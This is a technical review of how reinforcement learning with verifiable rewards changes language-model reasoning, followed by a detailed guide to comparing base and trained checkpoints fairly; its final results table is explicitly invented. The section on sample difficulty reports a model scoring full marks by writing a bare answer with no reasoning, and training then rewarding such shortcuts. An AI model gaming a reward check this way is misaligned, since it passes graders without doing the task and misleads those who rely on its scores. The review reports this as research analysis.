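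Zhou and Li found that the model lost most of its variety before the first calculation. When they gave the fully trained model only the opening of a kind of solution it rarely tried, such as "4 ×", the share of answers that reached a valid solution of that kind rose from 1.8 to 21.2 per cent. The model could therefore still finish many solutions that it rarely started. Blending the weights of some later layers with those from step 50 increased the share of solutions found by 37 per cent, without lowering first-attempt accuracy.

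### Problems the base model never solved

The total number of problems solved can fall even when a model solves new ones, so Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems. Their base model failed 265 of 976 test problems in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training set, the model solved 70 of those 265 at least once, but after 20 passes it solved only 38. By then it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved. Chen and colleagues conclude that RLVR does teach new reasoning, but that losses on other problems outweigh the gains.

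The evidence for new reasoning is weaker than these counts suggest. The trained model solved only 27 of the 70 problems more than once, and only three at least five times. Another 256 answers from the base model would probably have solved some of the 265 as well. If training made no difference and the two sets of 256 answers contained one right answer between them, it would be equally likely to be in either set. If they contained five, the chance of all five being in the trained model's set would be only 3 per cent. The evidence for losses is stronger by this standard, because the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

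Chen and colleagues also tested the idea by changing the training. When they updated the model only on problems it got wrong in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. They then developed a method that concentrates on problems the model rarely or never solves. With this method, pass@256 stayed at 78.5 per cent on OlympiadBench and barely changed on Minerva, from 80.9 to 81.1. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, which is three more problems out of 30. The method seems to prevent narrowing more reliably than it adds new abilities. Its first-attempt accuracy on OlympiadBench was slightly lower than that of ordinary GRPO, at 37.1 per cent compared with 39.6.

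Training on hard problems can also reinforce bad shortcuts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that training on easy and medium problems gave better results than training on the full set. On very hard problems, the rare right answer was often a fluke. In one case, the model got full marks on a geometry problem by writing "40" with no reasoning, and training then made such shortcuts more common. Chen and colleagues' experiment with all-wrong groups avoids this problem because it has no lucky answers to reward and only makes wrong answers less likely.

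The clearest case of new solutions comes from a different training objective, MaxRL, introduced in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With 4,096 attempts at each problem of the 2025 AIME, the model trained with MaxRL solved every problem that the base model or a GRPO-trained model solved, and three that neither did. The base model also assigned these new solutions very low probability, unlike the ordinary RLVR solutions that Yue and colleagues examined. But only 15 of roughly 12,000 attempts at the three problems succeeded, so the model did not learn to solve them reliably.

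Coverage has also risen in a much smaller model. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo 2 1B through reinforcement learning on school mathematics. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, and pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. The increase in pass@256 amounts to three of the 128 problems tested, and the starting point was an early stage of RLVR, not the base model.

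Bangera and Gupta still believe that training only made the model better at using what it knew. They inserted arithmetic errors into its solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activations. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 stages of the model's training, so its internal representation of these errors had hardly changed. The experiment tested only one kind of mistake in one small model.

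### Longer training and outside help

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that first-attempt accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent when training continued for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped. But the paper also examines 29 school mathematics problems that another model had got right only after reinforcement learning, and that model's base solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

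ProRL, a method from 2025, combines longer training with a wider range of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model. Its developers reported that it expanded the set of problems their model could solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a long training run that was planned but cancelled after a test on 30 problems. With 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had failed. The paper acknowledges that its experiments didn't use ProRL's recipe, and 30 problems are too few to establish whether longer training lets a model solve new problems.

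Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report the largest increase in coverage. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find those the model could barely solve or not solve at all. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 problems near that limit. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on these solutions, then applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times.

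Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than before training and 10.3 points higher than after ordinary RLVR. Because the method uses the teacher's solutions, it combines distillation with reinforcement learning, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation alone can expand coverage. The results are good evidence that a few well-chosen examples can help reinforcement learning get started on harder problems, but not that it could have started on them without help.

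### Finishing within the token limit

Part of a gain in accuracy may come from finishing more answers rather than from better reasoning. Developers limit how many tokens a model may write, and an unfinished answer scores zero. Suppose a model finishes 60 per cent of its answers and gets 80 per cent of those right, so its accuracy is 48 per cent. If training makes its answers shorter and it finishes 90 per cent, still getting 80 per cent of those right, its accuracy rises to 72 per cent.

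*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) measured this effect by comparing 20 publicly released models trained with reinforcement learning, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. The starting models had already learned to write out long reasoning, mostly by distillation, so the comparisons show what reinforcement learning adds at that later stage, not what it does to a base model. Yang sampled eight answers per problem and divided each change in accuracy into three parts: finishing in time, being right more often once finished, and solving problems on which the starting model finished all eight answers and got every one wrong.

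With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more answers accounted for 82 per cent of the change in scores on the two main test sets. Yang selected problems on which a trained model had gained by finishing more often within 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models scored 68 per cent on these problems and the starting models scored 44 per cent, but the starting models reached 80 per cent when given 64,000 tokens. Where the starting model already had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from more correct answers.

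Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just five still counted as new after further sampling and reading. Eight failed attempts is a low bar for saying that a model can't solve a problem, so the small number of new successes is more striking.

The collection included ProRL v2, a later version of the method with prolonged training. On physics, its whole gain at its own token limit came from finishing its answers more often. Yang doesn't count a problem as new if the starting model never answered it correctly but sometimes ran out of tokens. Counting those problems as new would put ProRL v2's gain on new problems at 6.7 points, so the case against prolonged training depends partly on which problems count as new.

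### Effects beyond mathematics

Most RLVR research trains on mathematics because the answers are easy to check. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether this training helps or harms other abilities. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by SFT from the written solutions of Qwen3-32B, a larger model, and the other learned by reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers. Each figure in the table is an average over four tests.

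| Tests | Base | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, including science and programming | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved all three averages, while SFT more than halved the score on tasks that need little reasoning. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, SFT lowered the score from 69.2 to 42.3, while reinforcement learning raised it slightly to 70.0. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's token probabilities much less than SFT did. This fits the earlier finding that a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers.

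Some of the differences probably reflect the form of the answers. The SFT model scored 2.3 on HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up information, compared with 35.7 for the base model. A score that low looks more like a failure to answer in the expected way than a loss of knowledge. Both kinds of training raised the score on a planning test from 10.7 to over 65, which suggests the base model often failed to give a usable answer.

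Later studies agree that reinforcement learning does less harm than SFT, but not that it reliably helps:

- *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base and identical training data. Reinforcement learning generalised well, and SFT sometimes caused forgetting.
- *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found less damage from reinforcement learning after training on mathematics alone, but only limited gains in other subjects.
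- *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning after distillation caused a negligible loss on IFEval.

The main exception is *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which trained Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on the same mathematics problems and found that their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Adding programming problems to the training improved programming but not every other task. Even with reinforcement learning, success in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to performance on other tasks, and results from Qwen models alone may not apply to other model families.

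### Small models and the frontier

Nearly all of these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and many relied on the Qwen family. Today's strongest systems are far more capable. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's heavily post-trained model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, so a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It shows that a post-trained system can go far beyond what the small models achieved. But nobody has published a comparison between Claude and its base model on such problems, so the proof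 doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning gave Claude new ways of reasoning or helped it make better use of what it had learned from text.

On long tasks, the distinction also matters less in practice. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and a base model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 28,500 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99.5 per cent, the model will succeed in 37 per cent of its attempts without learning any step that the base model couldn't write. Most of the experiments allowed no more than a few hundred attempts, so this proof would almost certainly have counted as one that only the trained model could solve.

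## How to compare a base model with its trained versions

Researchers who compare a base model with a finished chatbot often change the prompt, the sampling and the scoring along with the training, and any of these can produce a gap by itself. A comparison that keeps them apart takes six steps:

1. Choose checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from one lineage: the base model, then the versions after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).
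2. State the claim to test and pick the measure that fits it.
3. Fix the questions, prompts, sampling settings and token limit before running any model.
4. Run every checkpoint under the same conditions, then vary one condition at a time.
5. If an ability seems to have gone, test whether the model has lost it or only stopped showing it.
6. Calculate a margin of error for each difference between checkpoints.

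### Checkpoints and measures

The first step is easy when a base model and its trained versions are all public. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public base, SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo 2 in four sizes, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. A base model and its trained versions normally share a vocabulary, so their log losses per token are directly comparable.

Comparing successive checkpoints doesn't isolate the training objective, because each stage also uses new data and starts from the model the previous stage produced. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) therefore calls its comparisons between stages of OLMo 2 7B observational. Training two branches from different checkpoints gives better evidence. *Olmo 3* reports 1,000 steps of RLVR from both the SFT and the DPO model. The training problems were selected separately for each starting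 model, which might have favoured one branch, but the SFT model did about equally well with either selection. Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO, so it offers a check on whether the order matters.

Each claim in the dispute needs its own measure:

| Claim about the trained model | Measure |
|---|---|
| It predicts ordinary text less well | Log loss on documents published after training |
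| Its confidence is less reliable | Expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score, with AUROC |
| It predicts people or events less well | Log loss or Brier score on recorded choices and outcomes |
| It solves more problems at the first attempt | Accuracy, averaged over several single answers |
| It solves problems that the base model can't | Pass@k, with the same k for both models |
| It reasons more soundly | Trace error |

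Developers rarely publish calibration figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none of the reports included calibration.

### Prompts and answer tokens

Chat markers can help one model and hinder another, so a comparison should test both models with and without them, as Shapira and colleagues did in their format swaps. Adding the markers can also add hidden instructions. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) notes that the default system message for Qwen2.5-Math-7B asks for the final answer in a box, so even a prompt written without a format request ended up with one.

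Worked examples help a base model recognise the task. Yue and colleagues gave neither model examples, because examples might change how a model reasons. Their base models often wrote unformatted or nonsensical text, but produced usable answers with enough attempts. Omitting examples is therefore reasonable for pass@k at large k, but a first-attempt score then partly measures formatting. Testing both models without examples, and again with the same eight examples, addresses this problem. If the examples close the gap between the models' first-attempt scores, training had mostly taught the model what the question required.

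A base model's response to a question may not be an attempt at an answer. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that followed a question with a wrong answer and then explained why it was wrong, as a textbook might. A program that read only the first answer letter would have recorded a reasoning error.

Comparing the probabilities of the answer tokens avoids this, but only if their total is large enough. Suppose "A" has a probability of 3 per cent and "B" has 1 per cent. Rescaled to add up to 100 per cent, they become 75 and 25 per cent, although the model gave 96 per cent of the probability to other text. The 80 per cent cut-off that Shapira and colleagues used guards against this. A researcher should set such a cut-off in advance and also report the results without it, since the excluded models may not be typical.

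### Temperature and length

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. Suppose that, across a set of true-or-false questions, a model's probability of giving the right answer is spread evenly between one-third and 1. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, its average accuracy is 67 per cent. At temperature 0 it always gives the more probable answer, which is right for 75 per cent of the questions, so the score rises although the model hasn't changed.

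Using the same temperature for both models can still bias the comparison, because a trained model's probabilities are usually more concentrated. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that sampling more widely improved pass@k at large k and made up for some of the variety lost in reinforcement learning. Researchers can report results at a shared temperature and also at each model's best temperature, chosen using a separate set of questions.

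The token limit can determine the result of the comparison. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small RLVR model, with its starting model on the same 1,000 problems. The starting model had already learned long reasoning by distillation.

| Token limit | Starting model's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's first-attempt lead | Does the starting model overtake it? |
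|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | No |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | Apparently, but it could be chance |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | Yes |

The trained model's lead at a limit of 8,000 tokens shrank by more than half once the starting model had enough tokens to finish its answers. On programming problems, a limit of 2,000 tokens instead made the trained models score lower at every k. The limit should be high enough for nearly all answers to finish, and the results should include the share that don't.

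### Reading the answers

Most test scores depend on a program that finds the answer in the model's text. Lyu tested how much of a gain can come from that program alone by scoring the same outputs twice, once with programs copied from public code and once with a program that accepts an answer either in a box or in a sentence. The difference is the format gain:

format gain = gain with the usual program − gain with the program that reads both forms

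On 500 science questions, the measured gain from reinforcement learning was 30.6 points with a scoring program that read only boxed answers, and 9.8 points with a more flexible one. Two other public programs gave a gain of 1.0 point and a loss of 1.8. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, switching from the box-only program to the flexible one reduced the average gain from 22.5 to 4.0 points, so 82 per cent of the original gain came from answer format. When language models read the answers instead, the figure was 77 per cent.

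The problem doesn't affect every comparison. Before testing a 32-billion-parameter pair, Lyu said that a format share below 40 per cent would limit the conclusion to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The share was 2 per cent, so that limit applies. On free-form mathematics problems, both models boxed nearly all their answers. The finding therefore casts more doubt on claims that mathematical training helps with other subjects than on the gains in mathematics. Lyu also used new prompts, so the 82 per cent doesn't apply directly to published scores. Anyone who keeps the outputs can repeat the check without running the models again.

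Guessing can also inflate pass@k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a set of probability questions with only 30 possible answers, all of which a base model eventually solved. A program guessing at random among those 30 answers would have a 98.7 per cent chance of getting a given question right at least once in 128 attempts (1 − (29/30)¹²⁸). Tests of coverage therefore need questions with many possible answers, or someone to read the working.

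### Questions seen in training

Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested whether models had memorised problems by showing them only the first 80 per cent of each one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gave the right answer to 58.0 per cent of 500 MATH problems and 52.5 per cent of a 2023 competition set, but to none of the 2025 AIME problems. A Llama 3 model scored 2.8, 0 and 0 per cent on the same three sets. The AIME is also harder, which explains some of the drop, but a model can't usually answer half of a set of unfinished problems unless it has seen the full versions before.

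Both checkpoints may have been trained on the test questions, but this may not affect their scores equally. Reinforcement learning could make a memorised answer easier to produce, which would raise accuracy without improving reasoning. The safest test uses questions published after the last training stage.

Tu and colleagues also reran published RLVR models under standard conditions, with 32 answers per problem. Their scores were lower than the developers' in eight of 14 comparisons and higher in six, with an average drop of 2.2 points. Open-RS3-1.5B fell the most, from 46.7 to 30.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME. Different prompts, test versions and luck are more plausible causes than the one they give for part of the inflation, that developers averaged 64 answers per problem. Averaging makes a score steadier but doesn't raise it on average. Tu and colleagues estimate that random seeds and sampling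 settings alone can move an AIME score by 3 to 5 points. The comparisons cover only trained models, so they don't show how much the gains over base models would shrink.

A model can get a higher total score by guessing more often, even if it is no more accurate on the questions it answers. On a test of facts in the audit, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no usable answer to 2,492 questions, while a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 left only 76 unanswered. On the questions that both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4 and 17.5 per cent.

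Tu and colleagues recommend reporting five things:

- accuracy at every number of attempts, with the same budget for both models
- margins of error from at least three random seeds
- calibration and refusals
- the effect of rewording the prompt, if a language model does the marking
- a check for memorised questions, with a new test set

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that even hardware and software can affect mathematics scores, so all checkpoints should run on the same system.

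### Lost or hidden abilities

In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call an answer realised if the model's normal procedure produces it, and reachable if a specified search finds it within a fixed budget. If a model realises fewer answers after training, the missing ones may still be reachable. Rescaling the model's probabilities, changing the prompt and briefly retraining the model can help show whether they are.

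In **rescaling**, the researcher fits a temperature for each checkpoint on half of the data and measures calibration or log loss on the other half. If the result returns to the base model's level, training had mostly exaggerated the probabilities, though people who use the model without the correction still get the exaggerated ones. If a gap remains, a single temperature can't undo the change, but a different prompt still might. Zhou points out that rescaling is also a poor way to recover solutions that training has made extremely unlikely.

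Adding worked examples, the start of a newspaper article or the first lines of a solution to the prompt may bring back an ability that a model seems to have lost in training. If it does, the weights still support the ability, and training changed what the model does by default. If it doesn't, the researcher has shown only that those prompts didn't work. The researcher also needs to test the base model with the same prompts, since a good hint can improve any model.

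In Zhou and Li's experiment with number puzzles, a short opening was enough to recover many solutions. Yang tried the same with nine competition problems that the base model could solve but the trained model, ProRL-1.5B, couldn't. The trained model continued from the base model's correct working. None of 288 attempts succeeded after 128 tokens of that working, compared with 2.3 per cent after 2,048 tokens and 17.2 per cent after 4,096, which was nearly the whole solution. The trained model seems much closer to losing the ability to solve these problems, although its weights may still hold some of the relevant information. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, an Olmo 3 model's accuracy at recalling items from its prompt fell from 59 to 51 per cent during reinforcement learning on code, but the accuracy of a simple classifier reading its internal activations showed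 no clear decline.

**Retraining** gives every checkpoint, including the base model, the same short training on the original task, next-token prediction. If the trained model catches up with the base model, a little training is enough to repair the damage. If it stays behind, as the RLHF models did in *Predicting vs. Acting*, that amount of training wasn't enough, but more might be.

If a base model catches up after retraining, that doesn't prove it had the ability all along, because retraining can teach it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested a version of OLMo 2 7B from late in pretraining that solved 2.5 per cent of a set of synthetic school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. Random rewards carry no information about the answers, so any gain from them must draw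 on something the model already had. The larger gain from correct rewards could come from existing ability, new learning or both.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave every model reinforcement learning on one example, then on the test questions themselves, with the majority answer as the target. The gap between base and fine-tuned models on reasoning tasks largely disappeared. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task, not better reasoning. But the extra training may also have improved the base models' reasoning. The result does show that the earlier training gave little advantage on those tests once every model had the extra training.

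### Margins of error

A test with 500 questions is less precise than it looks. If a model gets 74 per cent right, the 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 500) = 0.038, or 3.8 points

A gap of 0.3 points between two models is one or two questions, and means nothing.

Paired comparison is sharper because it looks only at the questions on which the models differ. Questions that both find easy, or both find hard, no longer add noise. If the trained model gains some questions and loses others,

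difference = (gained − lost) / n

standard error = √( gained + lost − (gained − lost)²/n ) / n

Suppose accuracy rises from 74 per cent for the base model to 77 per cent for the trained version, which gets 25 questions right that the base model missed and misses 10 that the base model got right. Comparing the models question by question gives a margin of error of 2.3 points, so the true improvement is probably between 0.7 and 5.3 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a margin of 5.3 points, and the same improvement could be due to chance.

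On multiple-choice tests, guessing inflates the counts of questions gained and lost after training. If a base model and its trained version both guess independently on questions with four options, the trained version will appear to "forget" about 19 per cent of them (0.25 × 0.75). *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) corrects the counts for guessing.

Sampling several answers to each question also reduces the noise, but their average counts as only one observation. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five takes about 1,000 questions under similar assumptions. Questions about the same passage aren't independent either, and accounting for this tripled the standard error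 on the reading test DROP.

A researcher who compares three pairs of stages on six measures makes 18 comparisons. If they were independent and training had no effect, at least one would still look significant 60 per cent of the time. Software such as *evalci* (2026) corrects for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another safeguard, which is to compare two sets of samples from the same model. If the method finds a difference between them, the method is faulty. Neither safeguard accounts for chance variation between training runs, and developers usually publish only one run of each stage.

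### When pass@k curves cross

Judging whether a base model overtakes a trained one is harder than judging the gap at a single k. Pass@60 and pass@61 come from the same sampled answers, so their errors are almost identical, and checking every k separately makes a crossing more likely to appear by chance. Yang instead draws a band that should contain the whole difference curve 95 per cent of the time, and counts a crossing only if the band is entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

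Few published crossings pass this test. Yang re-examined nine public RLVR models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. For those four, the trained and base models' curves visibly crossed at between 25 and 74 attempts, but only one crossing met the criterion, and it no longer did after correction for the number of tests. The others may still be real, since 1,000 problems are often too few to confirm a small loss. Adding problems helps more than adding attempts per problem. For about a million answers in total, Yang estimated an 88 per cent chance of detecting DeepScaleR's loss with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts each, but 49 per cent with 1,000 problems and 512 attempts each.

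On 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters beat their starting models at the first attempt but fell behind them when given many attempts. One of them, DeepScaleR, led by 7.6 points at the first attempt and trailed by 2.0 at 128 attempts. Two trained models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss.

Yang's explanation is that "RLVR is a kernel, not a function", meaning that problems with the same success rate before training can have different rates afterwards. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL-1.5B solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Such splits lower pass@k even when average accuracy doesn't fall. If two problems start with a 10 per cent success rate and training moves one to 20 per cent and the other to 0, average first-attempt accuracy stays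 at 10 per cent, but pass@128 falls from almost 100 per cent to 50.

DeepScaleR never solved 33 problems, about 3 per cent of the total, that the base model had solved at least once. Yang stresses that the crossing disappears when these problems are removed. At the largest k it must disappear, because the base model can't score higher than DeepScaleR once every problem that only the base model solved is gone. The repeated wrong answers and the failed rescues are better evidence that these problems are special.

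In a controlled experiment, Yang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with either GRPO or SFT and tested them on 3,000 problems. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts per problem. After 4,096 attempts, they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, though a gap that small could be chance. The SFT version had solved 24 more than the base model, but it had learned from reference solutions, which gave it information the GRPO versions lacked.

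*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the base model overtakes any RLVR model with better first-attempt accuracy if both get enough attempts. Yang's 7-billion-parameter results don't refute this, because the base model could still overtake after 128 attempts. A claim that one model overtakes another is testable only if it states a number of attempts. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues propose replacing pass@k with an estimate of each model's underlying success rate and a range of plausible values.

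### Reading a results table

The numbers in this table are invented. Suppose a researcher tests four checkpoints on 1,000 recent news articles, 500 new mathematics problems with 64 answers each, and 2,000 multiple-choice questions.

| Measure (invented numbers) | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on news, in nats | 2.10 | 2.22 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| Log loss at the best temperature | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.24 | 2.25 |
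| Log loss after brief retraining on news | 2.06 | 2.09 | 2.13 | 2.14 |
| First-attempt accuracy | 58.0% | 66.0% | 66.3% | 74.0% |
| Solved within 64 attempts | 91.0% | 91.6% | 90.8% | 89.8% |
| ECE | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| ECE at the best temperature | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The paired margins are 0.01 nats for log loss, 2.5 points for first-attempt accuracy and 2.1 points for problems solved within 64 attempts.

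Text prediction clearly got worse, with loss rising by 0.21 nats and perplexity from 8.2 to 10.1. SFT added 0.12 nats and DPO added 0.08, so preference training caused less than half of the increase. The 0.01 from RLVR is within the margin of error. Rescaling narrows the gap to 0.15, so exaggerated probabilities explain less than a third of it. Equal retraining narrows it to 0.08, which suggests that more than half of the damage was easy to repair. The rest might need longer training or might be permanent.

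First-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points, nearly all of it from SFT and RLVR. DPO added only 0.3 points, which doesn't support the claim that preference training improved reasoning. The number of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by six. Suppose the final model gained 11 problems and lost 17. That difference is within the margin of error, so the table doesn't show that the range of problems the model can solve widened or narrowed. Even if the final model solved the 11 new problems every time, they would account for only 2.2 of the 16 points, so most of the improvement would have come from problems the base model could already solve occasionally.

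Calibration got much worse, mainly at the DPO stage, but temperature scaling corrects nearly all of the loss. AUROC hardly changed, so the final model's probabilities still separate right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the base model's. Without temperature scaling, however, the final model is far too confident.

No row measures whether the steps in the solutions are valid. Before claiming that the final model reasons more soundly, the researcher would need people, or a checker of known accuracy, to read the steps in a sample of solutions with right answers from each checkpoint.
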